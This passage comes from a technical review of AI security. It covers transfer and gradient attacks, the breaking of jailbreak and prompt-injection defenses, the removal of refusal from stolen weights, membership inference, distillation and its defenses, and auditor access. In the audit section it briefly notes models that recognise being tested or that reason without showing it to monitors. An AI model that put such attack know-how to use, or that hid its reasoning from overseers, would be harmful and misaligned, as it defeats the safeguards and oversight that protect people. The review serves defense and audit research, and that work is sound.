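After this many rounds, no image in the region can fool the substitute. But the proof also assumes that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round, so one of the altered images must have fooled the target before then. The limit is about 250 rounds with δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, as in the experiments, and ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, chosen for illustration.

The proof depends heavily on the last assumption. The assumptions can't all hold for a target that is truly robust around the image, because no permitted change could fool it. The proof therefore doesn't show that every classifier is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumptions checkable in practice and leave relaxing the last one to future work.

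In a test on two ImageNet classifiers using 100 images, the method succeeded every time, with an average of about 490 queries per image. The method keeps looking for a smaller change after its first success, so this figure mostly reflects the query budget.

Several older methods that query the target without a substitute also succeeded on every image when the target returned only labels, but the substitute attack needed smaller changes. Against one classifier, its largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 to 0.55 for the older methods. That average is above the search radius of 0.125, so the guarantee can't cover all of the substitute attack's successes unless the paper measures the two on different scales.

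### Reasons to distrust transfer results

Many published transfer rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Jalwana and colleagues point out that most experiments on images train the substitute and the target on the same images and labels, which an outsider may not have. When the two models shared both, the attacks reduced the targets' accuracy by 57.8–71.9%. When the substitutes were trained on separate images from the web, the attacks reduced it by 20.5–61.0%.

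The lowest figures came from substitutes that could distinguish only two classes. With the same sets of network designs and the best choice of classes, the loss from using separate images was only about 4 to 11 percentage points. Even this loss may overstate the effect of the data, because the substitutes in the shared condition covered all 1,000 of the target's classes and the others covered at most 25.

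A poor choice of substitute can also make a vulnerable target look safe. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied adversarial training, a defense in which a model learns to resist altered inputs by training on them. They computed attacks on small image classifiers with and without this training, then tried those attacks on larger classifiers. The table shows how often the larger classifiers still labeled the altered images correctly, averaged over 32 substitute-target pairs in each case, so a lower figure means a better attack.

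| Substitute | Targets with ordinary training | Targets with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial training | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training seems to protect target models when the attacks are computed on ordinary substitutes. The result reverses when the substitutes are also adversarially trained. Publishing a robust model may therefore give attackers a better tool against other robust models.

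*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited transfer of computed strings between language models to overfitting, meaning that the strings depend too closely on the parameters of the model used to compute them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports that such strings often transfer, but that researchers lacked a rigorous account of when and why. An attacker therefore can't count on any particular string working on another model, even if many do.

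### Gradients against search and human testers

The value of the real weights also depends on how much better attacks work with gradients than without them. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses for language models, most with a success rate above 90%, although most of the papers introducing those defenses had reported rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

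The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, so the results don't rank the methods. But they did try two methods on the same test against one defense, a protective prompt called RPO. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

Two other defenses were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Fixed attacks from an existing test succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. The human testers succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

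Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. With images, by contrast, simple gradient algorithms break defenses far more effectively than people can. Access to the weights therefore helps an attacker more against an image classifier than against a chatbot.

Newer work compares the methods by the resources they use. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) explains that researchers have limited attacks by different measures, such as queries, computation or elapsed time, which makes their results hard to compare. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation that three kinds of attack needed on ten language models. Gradient attacks became less effective as models grew, while attacks built from fixed templates, which need less computation, were affected much less. Gradient attacks computed on a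 substitute model could still transfer, which reduced the computation the attacker needed.

Attackers can also reuse what they learn about a target across many attacks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the target's responses. The attacking model reduced the target's accuracy to 2% on a task of judging how two sentences relate, within 20 queries per attack. It needed so few partly because it had already learned from the target. On models that generate text, it beat a strong optimization-based method in four of six settings.

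### When the real weights are still worth having

The weights are more useful to an attacker when the model's owner allows few queries. An attacker who has them can test thousands of inputs privately and send only one that works. An attacker with only a substitute model has to try each input on the real service, where the owner may see it fail. If each input had an independent 10% chance of transferring to the real model, five attempts would give a 41% chance of at least one success. If the owner blocked accounts after two suspicious requests, that chance would fall to 19%. An attack can fail even with the weights, because the service may have filters or hidden instructions that the weights file doesn't include.

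The weights also help more when no available substitute resembles the target. This seems true of image attacks on vision-language models, whose image components differ from model to model. It may also be true of the strongest commercial language models, since the largest target in the distillation experiment had only 27 billion parameters. But an attacker whose target is a lightly fine-tuned public model can download a close substitute, and so gains much less from stealing the target's weights.

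Defenders have a different reason to use the real weights. They need to know how a model holds up against the strongest attack, and a transfer attack may fail only because the substitute was poor. An auditor who tested the adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary substitutes would have reported 48% accuracy under attack, but a better choice of substitute lowered it to 13%. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an attack designed around a defense should almost always do much better than one that ignores it, and if it doesn't, the test is suspect. For language models, a defender should also try attacks based on search and reinforcement learning, as well as human testing, because a gradient attack can fail on a model that a patient person can break.

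## Reading the internals: mechanisms, training data and audits

An attacker does not need to understand how a model works to find an input that makes it fail. Interpretability research aims to describe what happens between a model's input and its output in terms people can follow. Anthropic (2025) calls the building blocks of this computation "features" and the processes by which they interact "circuits".

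In the two-unit network from the discussion of cryptanalysis, units A and B both have an activation of 5 at the input (3, 2). Their output weights are 1 and 3, so A contributes 5 to the output of 20 and B contributes 15. A researcher can check this by setting B to zero, which lowers the output to 5. Someone with only black-box access sees the output of 20 but can't see each unit's contribution or set B to zero.

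The activations at each layer of a large model form a long list of numbers, or vector, and a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. The dot product of the activations with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, if the activations are (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2. Researchers can also trace circuits by using gradients to estimate how much each unit affected the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's own hidden units, or neurons. Recording activations, switching units off and computing gradients all require white-box access to the model under study.

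How much a thief could learn from stolen weights depends on how readable they are. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood directly. Researchers had long thought that single neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained extra networks to separate the concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) support Cammarata's view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, where they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

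A model can still be hard to read as a whole even when its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Similar outputs from different internals

When two networks differ only by a weight symmetry, such as a reordering or rescaling of neurons, a researcher who knows the symmetry can translate any finding about one network's internals into a finding about the other's. A distilled copy comes with no such translation, so the question is whether similar outputs force its internals to be similar anyway.

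If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and the hidden vectors just before their last linear step span the whole space, then by a known theorem a single invertible matrix converts one model's vectors into the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only close. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no matrix comes close to matching their vectors.

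A small classifier with two-number hidden vectors shows how this can happen. Give it four labels, each with its own direction: cat points north, dog east, truck south and ship west. Every photograph's vector points toward the correct label, and each label's logit is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the two. A second classifier is the same except that dog and truck have traded places. These are the logits for a photograph of a cat:

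| | cat | dog | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Both classifiers give "cat" a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But in the first, the vectors for cats and trucks are exact opposites, while in the second they are at right angles. Multiplying opposite vectors by a matrix keeps them opposite, so no matrix can turn the first arrangement into the second.

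A copier who drew labels at random from the first classifier's probabilities would see "dog" for a cat photograph about once in 22,000 draws. A copier who saw the log-probabilities would notice the difference between the classifiers immediately, because the value for "dog" is about −10 in one and −20 in the other. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance based on log-probabilities and prove that models close by that measure must have similar vectors. Returning only text therefore constrains a copy's last layer much less than returning full log-probabilities. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers.

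The paper's evidence from trained networks is weaker than its theorem. Two image classifiers had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The KL divergence between the classifiers was above 1.1, so their behavior was not very similar. The example shows that equally good models can differ internally, which is less surprising than the theorem.

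Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, tests the reverse case, in which a model's internals come to resemble another's but its behavior does not. Han replaced all the transformer layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with random weights, kept its token vectors, and trained the damaged model to match the original's internal vectors, its output probabilities, or both. Han measured internal similarity with CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another.

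| Trained to match | CKA | Perplexity, relative to the original | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal vectors | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 times | about 0% |
| Output probabilities | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

A model can thus score 0.999 for similarity and still be useless, because CKA ignores rotation but rotation affects the model's later steps. Rotating every vector in the first toy classifier by a quarter turn would leave its CKA at 1 but make it classify every cat as a dog. According to Han, a model's function depends on its internal vectors together with the weights applied to them, so matching the vectors alone isn't enough.

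The experiment has some limits. Han matched only the vector for each text's last token, which left the other tokens unconstrained and may account for part of the failure. The score is hard to interpret because the damaged models scored about 0.90 before any repair, roughly the same as the working model trained on outputs. The student was also a damaged copy of the teacher, with the same design and token vectors. In a smaller test with two separately trained Qwen models, matching internal vectors alone raised the student's perplexity from about 21 to over a million, while matching outputs alone left it at 20.8.

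### What carries over between models

Separately trained models often share structure. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks from different random starts and found that the wider ones ended up more alike. They also cite many studies in which internal representations persisted across changes of dataset, architecture and training method. inneratom-ai reports that in four model families, larger models need more neurons on each token but a smaller share of their total.

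These are general regularities, but anyone who wants to change or audit a particular model needs its details. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" for two unrelated facts, one about a Gospel writer and one about a program that cracks passwords. Another model may well have a neuron with a similar role, but there is no reason to expect it in the same layer and position. The work on subliminal learning found that different models also tend to represent the same idea in different directions.

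Findings carry over best when one model came from the other. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, find that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. Someone studying a private fine-tune of a public model can therefore start with a good idea of what its neurons do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how well such findings apply to their closed models, but guesses that at least some of the work transfers.

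### What a thief could find

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a single direction in the activations. Someone with the weights could locate that direction and use it to remove safeguards, but fine-tuning can also remove them, so the method adds convenience more than a new capability.

Watermarks are harder to find. A thief with one copy of a model marked in the way Brown and colleagues tested would see only ordinary numbers. With two differently marked copies, the thief could subtract one from the other to see where they differ. An owner who marks each server's copy separately should therefore assume that a thief might obtain more than one.

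Reading weights used to take a specialist, but general-purpose AI models can now do some of this work. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to read, repair or rebuild them. The model could run a network at most 50 times and could not train one. It passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 in which the answer depended on real data it had not seen.

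In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) ran similar tests with Claude Opus 5.5. Given the weights of two fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model, Claude picked out the one trained to flatter users in all six attempts. It was much worse at identifying training data. When asked what three small language models had been trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters. Kundu concludes that Claude recognizes structures in the weights but guesses a likely answer when asked about training data.

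### Whether a record was in the training data

There are better ways to learn about a model's training data. The most studied is membership inference, which tests whether a known record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that access to the weights does not improve the best possible test.

The argument assumes that training is random and favors parameters with a low total loss. Specifically, the probability of ending up with parameters w is proportional to

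exp(−(1/T) × total loss of w on the training records)

where T measures how random the training is. Now compare two cases that differ only in whether the record z was included. The losses on all the other records appear in both and cancel. What remains is

log-odds that z was included = (τ − loss of w on z) / T + prior log-odds

where τ is a threshold that depends on z and the other records but not on w. If τ is 0.7, the loss on z is 0.2, T is 0.25 and the prior chance is 50%, the log-odds are 2, which is a probability of about 88%. The parameters enter only through the loss on z. An outsider can calculate that loss without the parameters if the service returns the probability of the correct label.

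Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, accept the derivation but reject its assumption. The formula for the probability of w fits a special training method whose steps shrink toward zero and which adds carefully chosen noise. Ordinary training takes steps of substantial size and stops after a finite number. Under a more realistic model of that process, the best test also depends on

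H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z)

where ∇ℓ(w, z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters, and H, the Hessian, records how quickly the slopes of the overall loss change as the parameters move. The product estimates how far, and in which direction, including z would have shifted the trained parameters. The test uses the size of that shift and its alignment with the pull of the other training records, neither of which an outsider can calculate from the loss.

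Suri and colleagues compared their test with LiRA, a leading black-box test, and with a test that uses only the loss. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, to estimate the expected loss in each case. The table gives each test's AUROC, the measure used earlier for jailbreaks. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Shopping records | Handwritten digits | Clothing photographs |
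|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| LiRA | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 |
| Using the parameters | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

On shopping records, the new test's advantage was larger when few false positives were allowed. When each test wrongly flagged one non-member in a thousand, the new test caught 7.5% of true members and LiRA caught 1%. On digits, LiRA was slightly better.

The tests used tiny networks, with at most 32 hidden units, because computing the Hessian takes so much computation. The new test also assumes that the attacker knows every other training record. When Suri and colleagues gave a black-box test the same knowledge in a separate comparison, the new test still scored higher, 0.791 to 0.737, so the parameters do seem to help. But without that knowledge, the new test performed far worse. A thief would rarely have those records, but an auditor working with the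 owner might, and the paper presents the method as a tool for auditors.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the 2019 result as a reason to study only black-box tests, whereas *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that visible gradients, weights or activations allow stronger inference. Results on language models don't settle whether white-box access helps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that a test using only a model's text output came close to the paper's white-box baselines and beat them on one difficult dataset. But researchers in this area often count access to token probabilities as white-box, so such a comparison may not involve the parameters at all.

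### Approximating the whole training set

An attacker may also want to know what the training set as a whole looked like. Weights are most informative about this when the attacker has them from both before and after fine-tuning, because the difference shows the combined effect of the new data. Suppose the small network with parameters 3, −6 and 2 has changed by (0.09, 0.018, 0.081). A training example at x = 5 has the gradient (10, 2, 9), which points in exactly the same direction as the change. An example at x = 1 doesn't activate the unit, so its gradient is zero and it can't have caused the change.

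Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They start with a large collection of public text and, for classification tasks, have the fine-tuned model label it. They then pick documents one at a time so that the sum of the documents' gradients points from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. To test the 1,000 chosen documents, they train a fresh model on them. The table compares this with training on randomly chosen documents and on the true data. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better.

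| Task | Random documents | Selected documents | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, 3-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, 1-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The selected documents work as a substitute for the training data but do not reconstruct it. The candidates came from Wikipedia, and by the paper's measure of distance, the selection was barely closer to the true data than a random one (1.07 against 1.11 for news, and 1.329 against 1.331 for web text). For the smaller Llama, choosing the text with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost as good as the 2.61 from using gradients, and an outsider could do something similar with log-probabilities alone. The gradients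 made a clear difference on news topics, where the perplexity method reached only 63%.

The method needs the starting weights and some knowledge of the training procedure. It suits public models whose makers publish both the starting and final weights, and private models built from public ones. A thief who stole only the final weights of a model trained from scratch would have no starting weights to compare them with.

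*WARP* (2026) estimates only the proportions in which a model's training data came from different domains. Its average error per share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) tries to recover the training examples themselves by searching for inputs whose gradients combine to produce the observed change in weights. Such a search adjusts inputs gradually, so it suits images better than text. That is why Morris and colleagues select existing documents instead of generating new ones.

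### What auditors need

Auditors, unlike thieves, have a legitimate reason to look inside a model, but they often can't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. It also argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model.

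The strongest support for this case comes from properties that outputs don't show. No query could distinguish the suppressed network from the untrained one in the earlier example, but anyone reading the weights would see the difference. In a realistic case, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviors that the fine-tuning had hidden. They also examined public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

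Outputs are also less informative for newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that Anthropic's team is therefore putting more work into monitors that read activations. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing a finished model is not enough.

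*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and points out its advantages. The results reflect how the system actually behaves, the same test works on any design, and the owner takes fewer risks than with deeper access. This is compatible with the other paper's claim that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Reading activations can't replace behavioral tests, because an explanation of a circuit is a hypothesis until someone checks it against what the model does.

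According to Apollo Research, until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

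OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Employee-like access overlaps with white-box access but isn't the same. An embedded evaluator can learn about unreleased models, monitoring and company procedures, none of which is in the weights. Whether the evaluator can also record activations or run a fine-tuning test depends on the tools the company provides. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone doesn't ensure useful results. But an evaluator working on the company's machines can study the real parameters without taking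 a copy, which isn't possible with a distilled substitute.

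## Access controls matched to what the attacker needs

Supervised access of this kind can satisfy an auditor. Attackers won't accept such terms, so a model's owner has to work out what each kind of attacker needs to obtain and restrict access to it.

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker must hold | Main routes | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a rival service | Many good outputs, and a base model to train on them | Accounts on the owner's service, often through resellers | Account checks, monitoring for coordinated use, hidden reasoning traces |
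| Recover a suppressed ability | The parameters, or a way to train them | Theft, published weights, a fine-tuning service | Weight security, screening of fine-tuning jobs, filtered training data |
| Compute a gradient attack | Gradients from the target or from a similar model | A public model, a distilled substitute, theft | Limits on failed attempts, checks separate from the model, weight security |
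| Study the internals | The parameters, and for some questions the starting weights too | Theft, published weights | Weight security, with supervised access for auditors |

### Why weight security and query limits don't replace each other

Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a distiller never accesses the file that stores them. The distiller sends queries, and the owner's servers use the weights to compute answers and return them, as they do for any customer. Even a data center that met the highest of RAND's security levels would have answered the prompts in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese laboratories.

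A query limit doesn't stop a thief who copies the weights file, because copying it takes no queries. The owner's filters and account bans don't apply either once the thief runs the model elsewhere. The one exception is an intruder who hides the weights in the service's answers to get them out, because a cap on outgoing data would slow the theft.

Query limits are also less effective against distillation than they seem, because an attacker can spread queries across many accounts. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In the July operation against OpenAI, users sent an average of four prompts each over the two busiest days. A per-account limit low enough to stop that operation would also stop ordinary customers, so the owner has to recognize which accounts belong together.

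### Withholding log-probabilities and reasoning

Log-probabilities are probably the easiest output for a provider to withhold. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that log-probabilities were widely available early on but few deployed models now return them. Withholding them makes it harder to recover the output matrix and to pick up hidden triggers. It mainly inconveniences researchers and developers who use them to measure a model's confidence. It does little to prevent copying of general ability, because large student models gained almost nothing from log-probabilities in the experiments described earlier.

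Hiding reasoning traces protects more valuable material, but the evidence conflicts on how well it works. In OpenAI's experiment, students trained on summaries did clearly worse than students trained on exact traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a model's reasoning summaries and final answers to a weak public model, which expanded them into full-length traces. The expanded traces only had to be about as useful for training as the hidden originals, not match them. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded traces improved about as much as students trained on full ones. The researchers tried this first with an open teacher whose real traces they could see, and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

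The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. OpenAI's students learned from the unaltered summaries, then had only a short round of reinforcement learning on security tasks. Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt the traces first and tested small students on mathematics. Security work may also depend more on details that a summary leaves out. Still, an owner should plan for an attacker who both rebuilds the traces and does the extra training, since any serious laboratory could.

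Later training matters so much because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the student sometimes produces one. A student that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and training can then make correct answers more frequent. If it succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, the chance falls to 6%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning does more for its accuracy on a single attempt. Using both worked better than using either alone, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters. A defense can therefore lower a student's score right after distillation without removing the occasional successes that the attacker needs for reinforcement learning.

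Withholding more of the answer would protect the model better, but it would also withhold what customers want. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher and a distiller who might send the same request for a mathematical proof. Leaving out steps would harm both.

### Checking accounts and watching for patterns

Most distillation requests look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning, which any company might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Other signs are shared payment methods and synchronized requests across accounts. Anthropic says it used such signs and request metadata to trace DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers.

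Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Resellers make these controls harder to enforce because they spread traffic across Anthropic's own interface and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each banned account with a new one. A company can see only the traffic on its own service, so Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share technical indicators with other developers.

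### Altering the outputs

An owner can also try to make the outputs themselves bad for training. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It tilts the teacher's next-token probabilities toward tokens that would harm a student. In simplified form, the chance of choosing a token is proportional to

p(token) × exp(λ × h(token))

where p is the model's own probability, h is an estimate of how much training on that token would raise a student's loss, and λ sets the strength. The owner estimates h with a stand-in student. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λ × h is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second token's chance rises from 40% to 64%. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

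The tilt also makes the teacher's answers worse. In the original tests, a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 20% reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%.

Libon and colleagues reran those tests with the same models and data but allowed for a slightly more capable attacker. They define an attacker by three things:

- the query budget Q, the number of calls to the service
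- the data budget D, the number of different prompts the attacker has
- the interface profile P, which covers what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what comes back

In most earlier tests, the attacker sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back, so Q equaled D. Libon and colleagues kept D at 5,231 prompts and changed the rest of the setup one step at a time.

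Their first change required no extra queries. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training significantly raised the student's accuracy. At the stronger settings, the original attacker's student had done worse than a student with no distillation. After the deletions, it did better than the undistilled student at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

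Next they raised the query budget, Q, so that the attacker could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest of the defense's five settings. Finally, they let the attacker use prefill, a feature of some services that lets the user supply the beginning of the model's answer. Supplying a single token raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and when the query budget was also larger, the defense had almost no effect at any of the five settings.

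Libon and colleagues also propose a way to choose a fair value of Q. An honest customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again, so the attacker should get at least as many attempts. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs an average of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, queries per question, which is about 7,500 queries for 5,231 questions. A stronger setting makes the answers worse, so customers need more queries and the attacker's fair budget grows too. With this budget, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings. This seems to be the defense's greatest weakness, because an owner can't limit retries without hurting the customers whose answers the defense has made worse.

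Other tests had similar results. Javaheri and colleagues altered a teacher's outputs at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the two least altered teachers did almost as well as students of the unaltered one, and better than a student that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become very bad. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) let the student adapt by giving more weight to the traces that seemed to teach it most. Libon and colleagues report that this also made such defenses significantly less effective.

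All of these tests used small models, so they don't show how a defended frontier model would fare. But an attacker with a laboratory's resources would have more options than these researchers did. Libon and colleagues want every claim about a defense to state the Q, D and P it assumes, and they want the defense retested whenever the interface changes. Anthropic has already removed prefill from recent Claude models, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

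Some providers already alter outputs or inputs in other ways. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that contained two measures against distillation. One quietly adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, and the other summarizes the reasoning between tool calls.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI has published the most specific figures on extracting hidden reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports them from the company's November 20 post. Six AI models acted as the attacker. They were given only what an outside customer would see, and they changed tactics in response to the target's answers. The table shows how often they succeeded on average.

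| Reasoning the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, gives the same figures for earlier questions.

OpenAI changed several defenses at once. It trained the model on attacks that had worked before, so that it would recognize and refuse attempts to draw out its reasoning. One classifier checks inputs and another checks outputs, including the values the model passes to outside tools, where reasoning could otherwise leak. The interface also ties each piece of encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if anyone edits an earlier message. This closes the flaw behind the July operation. Older, less protected models can no longer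 read a newer model's reasoning.

If each of July's 16,000 prompts had been an independent attack with the tested success rate, about 8,600 would have succeeded at 54.0% and about 32 at 0.2%. Real attackers wouldn't repeat the tested methods, though, and the July method was new to OpenAI. The company ran the test itself, and because the model and the defenses both changed between the columns, the figures don't show which change caused the drop. They also measure only the extraction of exact reasoning, which an attacker who rebuilds traces from summaries doesn't need.

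Anthropic's figures come from real traffic. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers Anthropic's own platform, so it could leave out copiers who moved to other companies' clouds, and it can't include copying that Anthropic doesn't notice.

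### What honest users pay

The classifiers sometimes block honest requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate below 0.1% and adds that customers may have to pay for blocked requests. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifiers would block 100,000 of every 100 million honest requests. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's post gives no false-positive rate.

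Developers also face a less visible problem. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool results. On OpenAI's newer models, that edit now discards the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, or to use its own tool for compressing the history.

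O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning altogether. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and the reasoning often shows the first sign that an autonomous program has stopped following its instructions. If customers can't read it, a misbehaving program runs longer before anyone notices. A summary preserves some of this warning but may leave out the step that matters. OpenAI can still monitor the full traces, so some of the oversight customers lose shifts to the provider.

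Researchers who build open models have reason to worry about strict enforcement. Interconnects calls the use of closed models' outputs for training a long-standing grey area. Account checks can't distinguish a public research project such as Olmo from a competitor by the prompts alone. Anthropic's extra checks also apply to students, security researchers and startups, many of whom have little time or money to spend proving who they are.

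### Contracts, and the law on distillation

Distillers most clearly violate a contract. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated the Chinese campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. OpenAI tightened its terms on November 20. They now forbid customers to use its models or outputs to write training data or tasks, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's. The ban applies even to someone who does this work for others and doesn't train a model. Anyone who wants to resell direct access to the models needs approval first, but a company can build a model into its own app without it.

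A contract is little help against a company in another country that signed up under a false name, so some American officials and companies want to treat distillation as theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Sokhansanj (2026) argues that current law rarely supports this. Copyright might protect the model's code, but distillation doesn't copy the code, and copyright doesn't cover the outputs unless a person contributed enough to count as their author. Distillation in itself doesn't copy a patented method either.

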